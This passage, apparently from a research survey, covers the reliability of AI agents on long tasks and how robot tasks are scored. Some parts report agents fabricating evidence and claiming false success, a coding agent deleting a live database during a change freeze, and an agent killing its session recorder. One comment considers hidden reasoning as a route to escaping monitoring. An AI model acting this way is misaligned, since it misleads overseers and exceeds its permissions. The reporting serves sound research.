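METR would need many more tasks to choose between them. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number. An agent that truly fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so it takes roughly 300 straight successes to rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths. Hamilton estimates that testing failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

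The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them have broken scoring or impossible instructions, a perfect agent succeeds 98% of the time and its measured 99% horizon is zero. When METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it identified problems in seven of the suite's 170 tasks, or 4%. Excluding those tasks raised the model's 50% horizon by 28%, and the effect at 99% would be far greater.

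Even 80% horizons are partly extrapolations. METR's curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks affect its shape at the short end. METR warns that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on tasks it usually fails, even if it gets no worse at anything. The estimates are also imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, with an interval from nine to 80 minutes.

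METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% ones. That seems reasonable up to a point, but it may not hold at the highest success rates if agents occasionally fail even the easiest tasks, as people do. METR mentions research estimating that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. An agent that failed one in 200 of the shortest tasks would have no 99.9% horizon, however long its 50% horizon became.

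### When half is enough

A 50% success rate can be useful if someone checks the result. Suppose a task would take a person two hours, and checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time and the person does the task after each failure, the person spends an average of 20 minutes checking and one hour working, which saves 40 minutes. In general, delegating saves time if the checking time divided by the time the person would need to do the task is less than the agent's success rate.

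A second attempt is harder to justify. Going by the pattern for GPT-5, a run that follows a failure succeeds only about one time in six. On average it would save 20 minutes of work, which is exactly how long the second check takes. Where a program can do the checking, such as by running a good set of tests on code, extra attempts take no human time, so even a low success rate may justify them.

Real checking is often slower than this example suggests. METR thinks reviewing, correcting and understanding an agent's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, at least in some areas, which would by itself prevent a tenfold speed-up for developers who review everything. In early 2025, when the best agents already had 50% horizons of about an hour, METR's study of experienced open-source developers found little or no gain from AI tools, even on short tasks. Longer horizons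 don't remove the work of checking either. METR points out that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work.

The checker also needs outside information to compare the work against. Li and colleagues give the example of an invented reference in a paper, which can look exactly like a real one. Searching for the cited work will expose it, but rereading the paper won't. They also argue for a check before any irreversible action, and cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database without permission during a freeze on changes. A review at the end of that run would have been too late to prevent the deletion.

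METR says that automating work that is both critical and hard to check may be worthwhile only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. According to METR's published curve, GPT-5 succeeds that often only on tasks that take a person up to about a minute.

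## Errors, recovery and written reasoning in software agents

METR records only final outcomes, so researchers who want to know when a run went wrong have to examine each step. Some use artificial tasks they can score at every step, and others read the logs of agents doing realistic work.

### Why one error often follows another

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that takes almost no skill. The model gets a dictionary that gives each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs, and the sequence of words is the plan, so the task tests only whether the model can carry out the plan.

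Five of the seven open models in the main test got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have a 50% chance of getting through about 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, whereas the formula *p*ⁿ assumes it stays constant. A turn counts as correct if the new total follows from the previous one, so the fall doesn't come from one wrong total making all later totals wrong.

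Accuracy could fall because the text in front of the model gets longer, or because that text contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at turn 1 even with no errors in the history, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute this to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and so to follow a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

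Larger models lasted for more turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but they were still less accurate when it contained errors, an effect called self-conditioning. Prompting models to write out their reasoning before answering, known as chain of thought, did not remove this effect either. The exception was Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have taught them to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. The set-up also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models treat each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns helped non-thinking models too,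 but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

These results come from 2025 models, and the newer evidence varies in kind. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records that the model had to number in sequence. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of its earlier answers so that the count was ten too high. This error caused no new ones, but in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When every later message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

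Agents on realistic tasks are also more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and bioinformatics, using step-by-step labels checked by people. In software engineering, the step after a correct one was wrong 3.0% of the time, while the step after a wrong one was wrong 40.4% of the time. For command-line work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

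This fits self-conditioning but doesn't establish it. Errors would also cluster if some tasks were much harder than others, or if an agent followed a bad plan through several wrong steps. Only an experiment that changes the history, like the one by Sinha and colleagues, can show that the earlier error caused the later one.

Errors also persist in the code an agent writes. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, developed software features in two to ten stages. At each stage, the agent extended its own earlier code without being told whether that code had passed the hidden tests. Agents passed the tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% of the time after a failed one. Some features are harder than others at every stage, which must account for part of the difference. But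 72.9% of the later stages that failed contained a defect inherited from earlier code, according to the paper's analysis.

The strongest agent, built on Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of the features. Training a model to reason may stop it from imitating the mistakes in its transcript, but a faulty function stays in the code until the agent finds it.

### Where errors enter and how long they stay hidden

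An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up, then sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

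*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run to show why a step count is a poor measure of a long task. The run took many steps, but only two of its actions mattered. A reviewer who saw only those two would have known enough to stop the run.

The main study examined 95 other runs, all failed, from six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions. A separate copy of Claude read each log in full and traced the failure back to the earliest fault that led to it. The fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the gap between the fault and the visible failure was typically 67% of the run's length. In 42% of runs, the fault was a bad decision made with adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out.

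In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

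Claude also judged which kinds of check would have observed the fault and been able to act on it:

| Check | Share of failed runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start of the task | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them | 43% |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 40% |
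| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Tests | 21% |

Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state, a common safeguard, would have been enough to recover from the failure in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it after a restore.

Nobody re-ran the agents with these checks in place, and the percentages are probably too optimistic. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the independent judge by having a second model read runs in progress. Even when given the task's requirements, the model recognised only 28.8% of the cases in which the run could no longer be recovered. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before that point. Even if the log contains evidence of a failure, a judge can miss it among everything else there.

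The exact figures for where faults first occur may also be unreliable, because language models are bad at finding the first mistake in a run. When Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on this task, the best score was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in command-line work. Human annotators had marked the step they considered decisive in 88 of the 95 runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. Some disagreement is natural, since the decisive step can come after the original fault.

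The main finding, that agents make errors early in a run that only become visible later, is better supported. Zhao, Li and colleagues had people check and finalise the labels on 1,184 failed command-line runs by seven models, most of them from 2025. The median failed run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

One of these runs shows how an error can stay hidden for so long. An agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong directory. No error appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository and got a message that there was no repository.

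Wang, Wen and colleagues report that none of the responses in their 95 runs fully removed the fault. Their sample excluded any run in which the agent recovered and succeeded, so this result does not show that agents cannot recover. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs they examined included at least one error from which the agent had recovered.

### Recovery prompted by outside feedback

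Agents get feedback from error messages, failing tests and changes on a screen. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counted how often agents repair their errors when this feedback is their only help. The study found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks, and the agents repaired 725 of them, or 52%. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. On desktop tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%.

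Agents completed the task in 60% of runs where they repaired every error. When they repaired only some errors, the rate was 18%, about the same as when they repaired none. Longer tasks give agents more chances to leave an error unrepaired, so an agent that repairs 50% or 60% of its errors may still fail at them.

Rahman and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an agent recovers only if it then solves the task. By that standard, agents recovered from their first mistake in 30.5% of runs. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. In software engineering, agents overlooked the error in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. In command-line work, they usually noticed the error but solved the task only 19% of the time.

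They attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test reveals an error the agent overlooked, and a passing test confirms that the repair worked. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. The explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of work come from different benchmarks, and the command-line tasks may have been harder.

An agent also has to respond to the feedback it gets. In the runs studied by Zhao, Li and colleagues, error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). The agent responded to at least one such signal before it was too late in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts took a median of 12. An agent that has been repairing the same fault for a dozen steps has quite possibly misdiagnosed it.

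The best controlled test of feedback found almost no benefit from letting agents run code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 software bugs to fix, with and without the ability to run the project's code. In one comparison, Claude Code fixed 64% of the bugs when it could run code. When it couldn't, it fixed 63% and used less than half as many tokens. Across the two commercial agents, the average gap was 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

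The reason seems to be that the agents' own tests were too weak. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed fixes had passed the agents' own checks. This shows that access to tests doesn't help if the tests miss the error. Feedback could still help on longer tasks, because the bugs here were fairly easy to repair, and more than half of the cases needed only one edit. The agents in *FeatureArc* could also run tests, but their tests rarely covered earlier stages, and in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure the agents never noticed the earlier error.

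A failed test gives an agent another look at its own code and a specific case in which the code goes wrong. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small code models, separates the two and finds that the benefit came from the specific case, not from seeing the failed program again.

### Self-review without feedback

A model can also reread its own answer and revise it with no new information, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. In doing so, it may change a right answer to a wrong one. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, measured how often five models changed right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones. The table gives the results for two of them, as percentages of all questions.

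| Task | Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0 | 75.6 → 93.6 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0 | 97.0 → 100 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 35.0 → 34.5 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0 | 2.9 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Expert exam, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
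| Expert exam, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6 | 9.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

In the logic puzzles, the model must find true and false values that satisfy a formula. Finding them is hard but checking them is easy, so having the model review its answer helps nearly as much as a test. On the other tasks, the model has no simple way to tell whether its first answer was right. On the expert exam, Haiku changed more than three quarters of its correct answers to wrong ones. It had got only 11% right at first, so many of those answers were probably lucky guesses, and replacing them did little harm on average.

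Across all five models, self-review improved the average score on every benchmark. But Gemini 3 Pro changed about 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones on the multiple-choice reasoning questions. If an agent reviewed each of 20 correct steps with the same error rate, and the reviews were independent, it would have only about an even chance of leaving them all correct. It would make sense to save self-review for results that are easy to check, and to keep a copy of the original.

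Stronger models may not be better at correcting themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three older models on mathematics problems. The most accurate model corrected only 17% of its errors without help, while the two weaker models corrected theirs at 1.6 to 1.7 times that rate. The paper proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, points out that this problem could get worse as models improve. The evidence is thin, because the strongest model made only 30 errors and corrected about five of them. Its errors may also have been on the hardest problems, where a second attempt is least likely to help any model.

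Self-review may often have no effect on a coding agent's work. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) found that repeated self-verification led to few changes in the code the agent submitted. Starting the agent with a different approach to the problem worked better, producing correct repairs that other attempts had missed.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Models depend heavily on written reasoning for long problems. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add several dictionary entries in a single turn, the large model DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even four without writing out its work. DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason before answering, added more than 100, and GPT-5 added 2,176.

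Researchers have also estimated time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. One motive is safety, since a model that can work out a plan without writing it down could more easily hide it. Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025) applied METR's method to mathematics problems, with human times estimated by Claude Opus 4.5. A later project, *Think Fast*, used a much wider range of tests, including puzzles, code and science questions. It estimated GPT-5.5's 50% horizon without a chain of thought at 3.0 minutes, with a confidence interval from under one minute to 62 minutes.

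In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applied 37 of these tests to GPT-6 Astra and, like METR, ran short of hard tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests. On the 31 tests with short answers, the fitted curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests with human times of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

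One commenter objected that the assumption largely determines the answer, and that Astra might well succeed on about half of new tasks that take people two to four hours. The commenter concluded only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes, if it exists at all, which seems safer. Astra's horizon also ranged from about 15 seconds on a type of number puzzle to more than two hours on a test of monitoring for sabotage. Astra still clearly improved on GPT-5.5, scoring at least as well on 33 of the 37 tests and 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

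Models have far longer horizons when they are allowed to reason and use tools. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes, about 70 times the estimate for the newer GPT-5.5 without a chain of thought. Astra's horizon grows from between 15 and 40 minutes to roughly a working week, a factor of 60 to 160.

This gap can't be attributed to written reasoning alone, because METR's agents also have tools and many steps, while the short-answer tests allow a single immediate response. The tasks and the sources of the human times also differ. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same tasks with its reasoning turned on and off. Still, the gap suggests that today's models cannot do most long tasks without recording intermediate results, whether in a chain of thought, a file or the code itself.

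An agent may be able to hide more than a few minutes' worth of planning. Another commenter on the Astra estimate pointed out that a model could repeat short stretches of unwritten reasoning any number of times during a long task. A third replied that 15 to 60 minutes is not enough to plan an escape or evade good monitoring, provided AI companies are reasonably competent and the model did not deliberately underperform on the tests.

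### Written reasoning as evidence about a run

Evaluators read an agent's reasoning because its actions often don't explain a failure. In one run studied by Zhao, Li and colleagues, an agent that had to create a shared directory put it in the wrong place. Its reasoning, but not its commands, showed why. The agent had seen the message "sudo: not found", which means only that a program called sudo is not installed, and concluded that it lacked permission to use the right location.

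With many such cases, evaluators can sort failures by cause. Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to information that the agent had, or could easily have checked, but ignored, forgot or misread, and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill. The distinction matters for developers because more training in programming would do little for an agent that doesn't check which directory it is in.

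An agent's written reasoning also helps show whether it noticed its own mistake or reacted to an error message. Rahman and colleagues had language models read what each agent wrote after its first mistake and record whether it acknowledged the error and, if so, what prompted the acknowledgment. The figure of one run in seven comes from these records.

However, an agent can notice an error without saying so in writing. Of the 725 repairs that Duan and colleagues counted, 172 showed no visible sign that the agent had recognised the error. They describe, for example, a shopping agent that keeps switching between two pages to no purpose, then simply picks the right product and moves on. Rahman and colleagues call their count of unnoticed mistakes a lower bound, but the count would be too high if agents silently recognised some of those mistakes.

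Extra text can help a model even if the text contains no reasoning. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra, adding the numbers 1 to 500 to each question raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%, though the model wrote no reasoning. Presumably the extra text lets the model do more computation before it answers. A reader could not tell from the numbers how the model reached its answer.

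An agent's account of its work can also be false. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that in 26% of failed runs the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, usually starting when the run could no longer be saved. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating likewise made passing scores an unreliable sign that it had done the work.

Some causes of failure never appear in an agent's written reasoning because they lie outside the model. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had cut off the managing agent in 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs. This finding comes from a text search of the logs, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

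Agents can take dangerous actions without mentioning the danger. In a safety audit, Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting files that the task did not require the agent to touch. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases, and three quarters of the actions were irreversible. A keyword search of the logs missed 77% of the unsafe actions. One agent shut down the process that was recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

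## How multi-step robot tasks are scored

METR's tests of software agents end in a pass or a fail. Robotics researchers usually count partial progress too, because robots still leave most long tasks unfinished, and scoring them all zero would not show which robot came closest. A score of 64% can mean that a robot finished 64% of its runs, or that it finished none but got about two thirds of the way through each.

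### Nine dishes out of ten

Suppose a robot has to load ten dishes from a table into a dishwasher. It loads nine, then drops and breaks the tenth. Researchers could score this run in four common ways.

Under full success, the run is a failure. It counts the same as a run in which the robot never moved.

Partial credit is the share of subgoals that the robot met. If each dish is one subgoal, a robot that finishes nine out of ten dishes scores 0.9. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, which ranks robot policies on simulated housework, uses a measure of this kind called the Q-score. The organisers argue that the Q-score compares policies more smoothly and reliably than a plain success rate.

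A chain score is the number of instructions a robot carries out in a row. It became popular with CALVIN, a simulated benchmark from the early 2020s in which a robot arm gets five short instructions, receiving each one only after completing the one before. The score is averaged across chains, so it falls between zero and five. For example, a robot that completes five instructions in one chain and four in another averages 4.5.

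The number of steps describes the task more than it describes how the robot performed on a given run. If grasping a dish and placing it count as one action each, the job has 20 actions, and the robot completed 19 of them.

| Score | Robot breaks the last dish | Robot breaks the first dish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average chain, out of five | 4.5 | 2.5 |
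| Actions completed | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Only the chain score depends on when the error happens, because the test stops the first chain as soon as the dish breaks. None of the four scores distinguishes a broken dish from one the robot left on the table, although the owner would care about the difference.

Some evaluators score a run by the highest stage the robot reached at any point, even if it later undid the work. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*. Under it, a robot that loaded all ten dishes and then broke one while closing the door would get full marks.

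Averaging partial-credit scores over many runs loses more information, including how often the robot finished the task. *RoboHarness* (2026) lists the partial-credit scores of the model RoboCoder-27B in five attempts at each of ten BEHAVIOR tasks. The model averaged 0.77 at setting mousetraps but never finished the job. It averaged only 0.60 at turning on a radio, even though it fully succeeded in three of the five attempts. On the task closest to the dishes example, cleaning up plates and food, it averaged 0.26 and never earned more than two sevenths of the credit.

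Average chain length can also make a policy look more reliable than it is. If a policy has an independent 90% chance of completing each instruction, its expected chain length is 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁵, or about 3.7 out of five instructions, but it completes all five only 59% of the time.

### Full-length housework in simulation

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) consisted of 50 full-length household tasks in a realistic simulator. It supplied 10,000 demonstrations that people had recorded by operating the simulated robot. These totaled more than 1,200 hours, or about seven minutes each on average.

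According to the winning team's paper, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the robot had twice as long to do each task as people took in the demonstrations. The objects and the robot started in new positions, but the required sequence of actions stayed mostly the same, and the test included no new tasks or types of object. Even so, the winner, Robot Learning Collective, got a Q-score of only 26%.

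One obstacle was that different stages of a task can look the same. When the robot picks up the radio at the start, its cameras show nearly the same images as when it puts the radio back near the end. A policy that uses only the current images can't determine which movement comes next. The winners added a component that tracked the stage.

The 2026 challenge had 100 tasks and a tighter limit of one and a half times the length of the demonstrations, but scores still rose a good deal. On the published test set, the system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) finished 45.4% of its 1,000 runs and had a Q-score of 0.64. It finished 88 of the 100 tasks at least once. The project's single trained model, on its own, finished 27.2% of runs.

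New tasks don't explain the rise. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes the ninth-placed entry, reports that the team's Q-score on the 2025 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371 despite the shorter limit.

The gap between partial and full credit varies widely by task. In the validation results of the second-placed entry, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), the robot had a Q-score of 0.90 both for cooking hot dogs and for putting away toys, but it fully completed the hot dog task in 90% of runs and the toy task in only 40%. Presumably, leaving out one toy is enough to keep a run from counting as complete. At chopping wood, the robot scored 0.35 in each of three rounds of testing and almost never finished, so it seems to keep getting stuck at the same stage.

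The ninth-placed team also tried replacing its trained policy with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on 14 tasks, and the Q-score on those tasks rose from 0.108 to 0.639. The team chose the tasks because the policy did badly on them, which biases the comparison in favour of any replacement. But such a large gain suggests that the simulated robot was physically capable of much of the work and that the policy was the limiting factor.

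### MAGMA-Bench and the length of a task

BEHAVIOR doesn't sort its tasks by length, and companies count steps in their own ways. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, October 2026) defines a task's length as the number of successful skills in an expert's solution. A skill is an action such as taking an object, putting it down or pressing a button. An agent that needs several tries to grasp a cup uses more skills, but the task's length stays the same.

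The benchmark has 99 tasks of 10 to 90 skills each, divided into five bands. The tasks include laundry, making coffee, clearing tables and deliveries, and some require an agent to direct two or three robots at once. The agent picks a skill and receives a structured report of the result, while the simulator moves the robot. Failures therefore can't come from poor movement or perception, unless the researchers introduce such faults on purpose.

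Each task has several disturbed versions. In one, skills sometimes fail and the robot overlooks objects. In another, the user changes the instructions or preferences midway. A third requires the agent to suspend a job, do something else and then resume, and a fourth combines several disturbances. Including different wordings, there are 1,254 runs.

Bernat and colleagues give exact results by band for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before and after they trained it on more than 260,000 examples of correct decisions:

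| Band | Skills in the expert solution | Full success before training | Full success after training | Subgoals completed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10–15 | 2.4% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Medium | 16–30 | 1.7% | 39.3% | 66.6% |
| Long | 31–45 | 1.6% | 32.4% | 52.7% |
| Very long | 46–65 | 0% | 30.0% | 53.4% |
| Extreme | 66–90 | 0% | 21.9% | 37.2% |

These figures allow a rough test of whether each step carries the same risk. If it does, the trained model's success rate in the short band implies that it fails at about 2.5% of skills. That rate would give 56% success in the medium band and 14% in the extreme band. The actual figures are 39% and 22%, so success falls faster than predicted at first and more slowly later.

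Extreme tasks are also more likely than short ones to need more than one robot (12 of 28, compared with 3 of 13). On undisturbed tasks, the trained model succeeded 67.6% of the time with one robot and 11.4% with several, so some of the decline in success on longer tasks comes from coordination. When Bernat and colleagues compared the shortest and longest versions of the same kind of job, the share of subgoals completed still fell by 1.5 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model.

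They also tested two leading models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, on 215 of the runs. Gemini's success rate fell as tasks got longer, while GPT-6.1 Sol's rose and fell from one length band to the next without a steady decline. GPT-6.1 Sol completed about 74% of undisturbed tasks, whether it directed one robot or several. It failed the rest even though it did not have to handle motor control.

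Disturbances further lowered both models' success. Gemini lost fewer of its successes when skills failed at random than when a user interrupted it. GPT-6.1 Sol successfully resumed suspended work in 12 of 21 cases, while the trained Qwen model did so in none of its 12.

Across the models, more than 60% of failures ended with the agent either replying with text when it should have acted or making no progress until time ran out. Some of the other failures may be scoring errors, because another language model judges the agents' spoken answers and could wrongly reject some of them. Rejected answers account for 19.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures.

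### Real robots in homes

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain sorted real robots' abilities into five classes. At the "early research stage", robots have done only fragments of a task. At "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. At "validated in lab", they can do most of the task fairly reliably in a controlled setting. The top two classes are pilot deployment, where robots are in real use within a limited area or scope, and production deployment, where they have proved their economic value.

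| Household task | Class in February 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | early research stage | apart from specialised machines, no robot had made pasta or a salad |
| Water plants | significant limits in lab | robots spilled water and poured it on leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | significant limits in lab | no robot had combined dishwasher, storage and surfaces |
| Take out the trash | significant limits in lab | no robot had taken the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
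| Fold basic laundry | validated in lab | success fell from 95% on T-shirts to 75% on items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | validated in lab | robots often failed at the first try |

None of the six tasks had reached pilot deployment, although robots were already delivering food in several cities and picking goods in warehouses. The low ratings partly reflect how much each task includes. Loading a dishwasher, rated on its own, was close to "validated in lab".

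Speed also varied by task. Robots usually took three to ten times as long as a person, but a robot took about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

The best-known test of difficult household skills was the "Robot Olympics", a set of challenges such as unlocking a door with a key. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the widely used policy π0.5, attempted them with under nine hours of training data for most tasks, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. The robots had only cameras, although the tasks' inventor had expected some tasks to require a sense of touch. They could do the tasks much sooner than expected, and in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the inventor admits to having "wildly underestimated" such robots.

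Rivière and Denain regard transfer, the ability to handle new homes and objects without retraining, as the main bottleneck. Laundry and tidying were the only household tasks with good evidence of it. One Physical Intelligence policy folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and another tidied unfamiliar bedrooms after training on data from about 104 homes. Nobody had shown that a robot could handle an unfamiliar appliance or a dishwasher that was already nearly full.

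### General-purpose models in control

Evidence about transfer from models with no robot-specific training began to appear in September 2026. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control two simulated arms on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the positions of both arms, then gave a new target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary software calculated the joint movements. Each run allowed up to 100 calls to the model, and the simulator also limited total movement.

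Across 2,100 runs, Astra fully completed an average of 22.5% of tasks, with five categories weighted equally. The best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard completed 19.3%. The older GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same controls, so Astra's result doesn't apply to all general-purpose models.

A month later, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, let Astra write short programs instead of choosing one movement at a time. A program could measure an object in the camera images, attempt a grasp, check the width of the gripper and try again, all within one call to the model. The limit was again 100 calls, but the average run used about 26, took nearly 13 minutes and cost about $2.40.

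| Success on simulated RoboDojo | Average | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained policy, 10 September (DM0.5) | 19.3% | 11.0% | 16.8% | 19.5% | 47.4% | 2.1% |
| Astra choosing each movement | 22.5% | 30.5% | 4.0% | 8.3% | 38.7% | 31.0% |
| Best leaderboard entry, 9 October (VPP2) | 32.3% | 29.5% | 35.2% | 37.0% | 55.6% | 4.1% |
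| Astra writing programs | 51.6% | 45.8% | 37.3% | 48.0% | 63.0% | 64.0% |

Astra's early lead came from tasks that depend on understanding an instruction. It did worse than the best trained policy on precise and long tasks. By 9 October, newer entries had pushed it to tenth place. Writing programs helped most where direct control had been weakest, but on a task that requires pressing a button a given number of times, Astra scored 70 out of 100 by direct control and zero with programs. Si and colleagues suggest that the programs got no feedback on whether a press had worked.

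The comparison with trained policies isn't entirely even, because in the September test Astra received a description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies did not. Grid Robotics's *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that other RoboDojo tests of Astra also differ in the task knowledge they supply and the number of actions they allow, which makes their results hard to compare.

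Astra also came out ahead on benchmarks other than RoboDojo. Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra had a 98% success rate on ten simulated tasks from RoboLab, mostly picking up and placing objects, compared with 34% to 36% for three trained policies. Astra also beat several trained navigation systems at following directions and finding objects in simulated buildings. However, it was very poor at turning an object between a robot hand's fingers, which a policy trained for that task did well.

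The team's household tests are the most relevant to transfer. They used 15 tasks from RoboCasa365, a simulator of kitchen work, with five runs of each. On simple tasks that π0.5 had been trained on, it succeeded in 13 of 25 runs and Astra in seven. On multi-stage tasks that π0.5 had not been trained on, it succeeded in one of 25 runs and Astra in 14. The samples are small, but the reversal is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

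Combining a general-purpose model with a trained policy gives mixed results. Anthropic found that policies supervised by a model did worse overall than policies alone, though the strongest models helped with tasks that the policy couldn't do. In the Galbot Team's household tests, Astra and π0.5 together completed 38.7% of runs, compared with 33.3% for Astra alone and 22.7% for π0.5 alone, but the pair failed all five runs of a coffee mug task that π0.5 had completed three times by itself.

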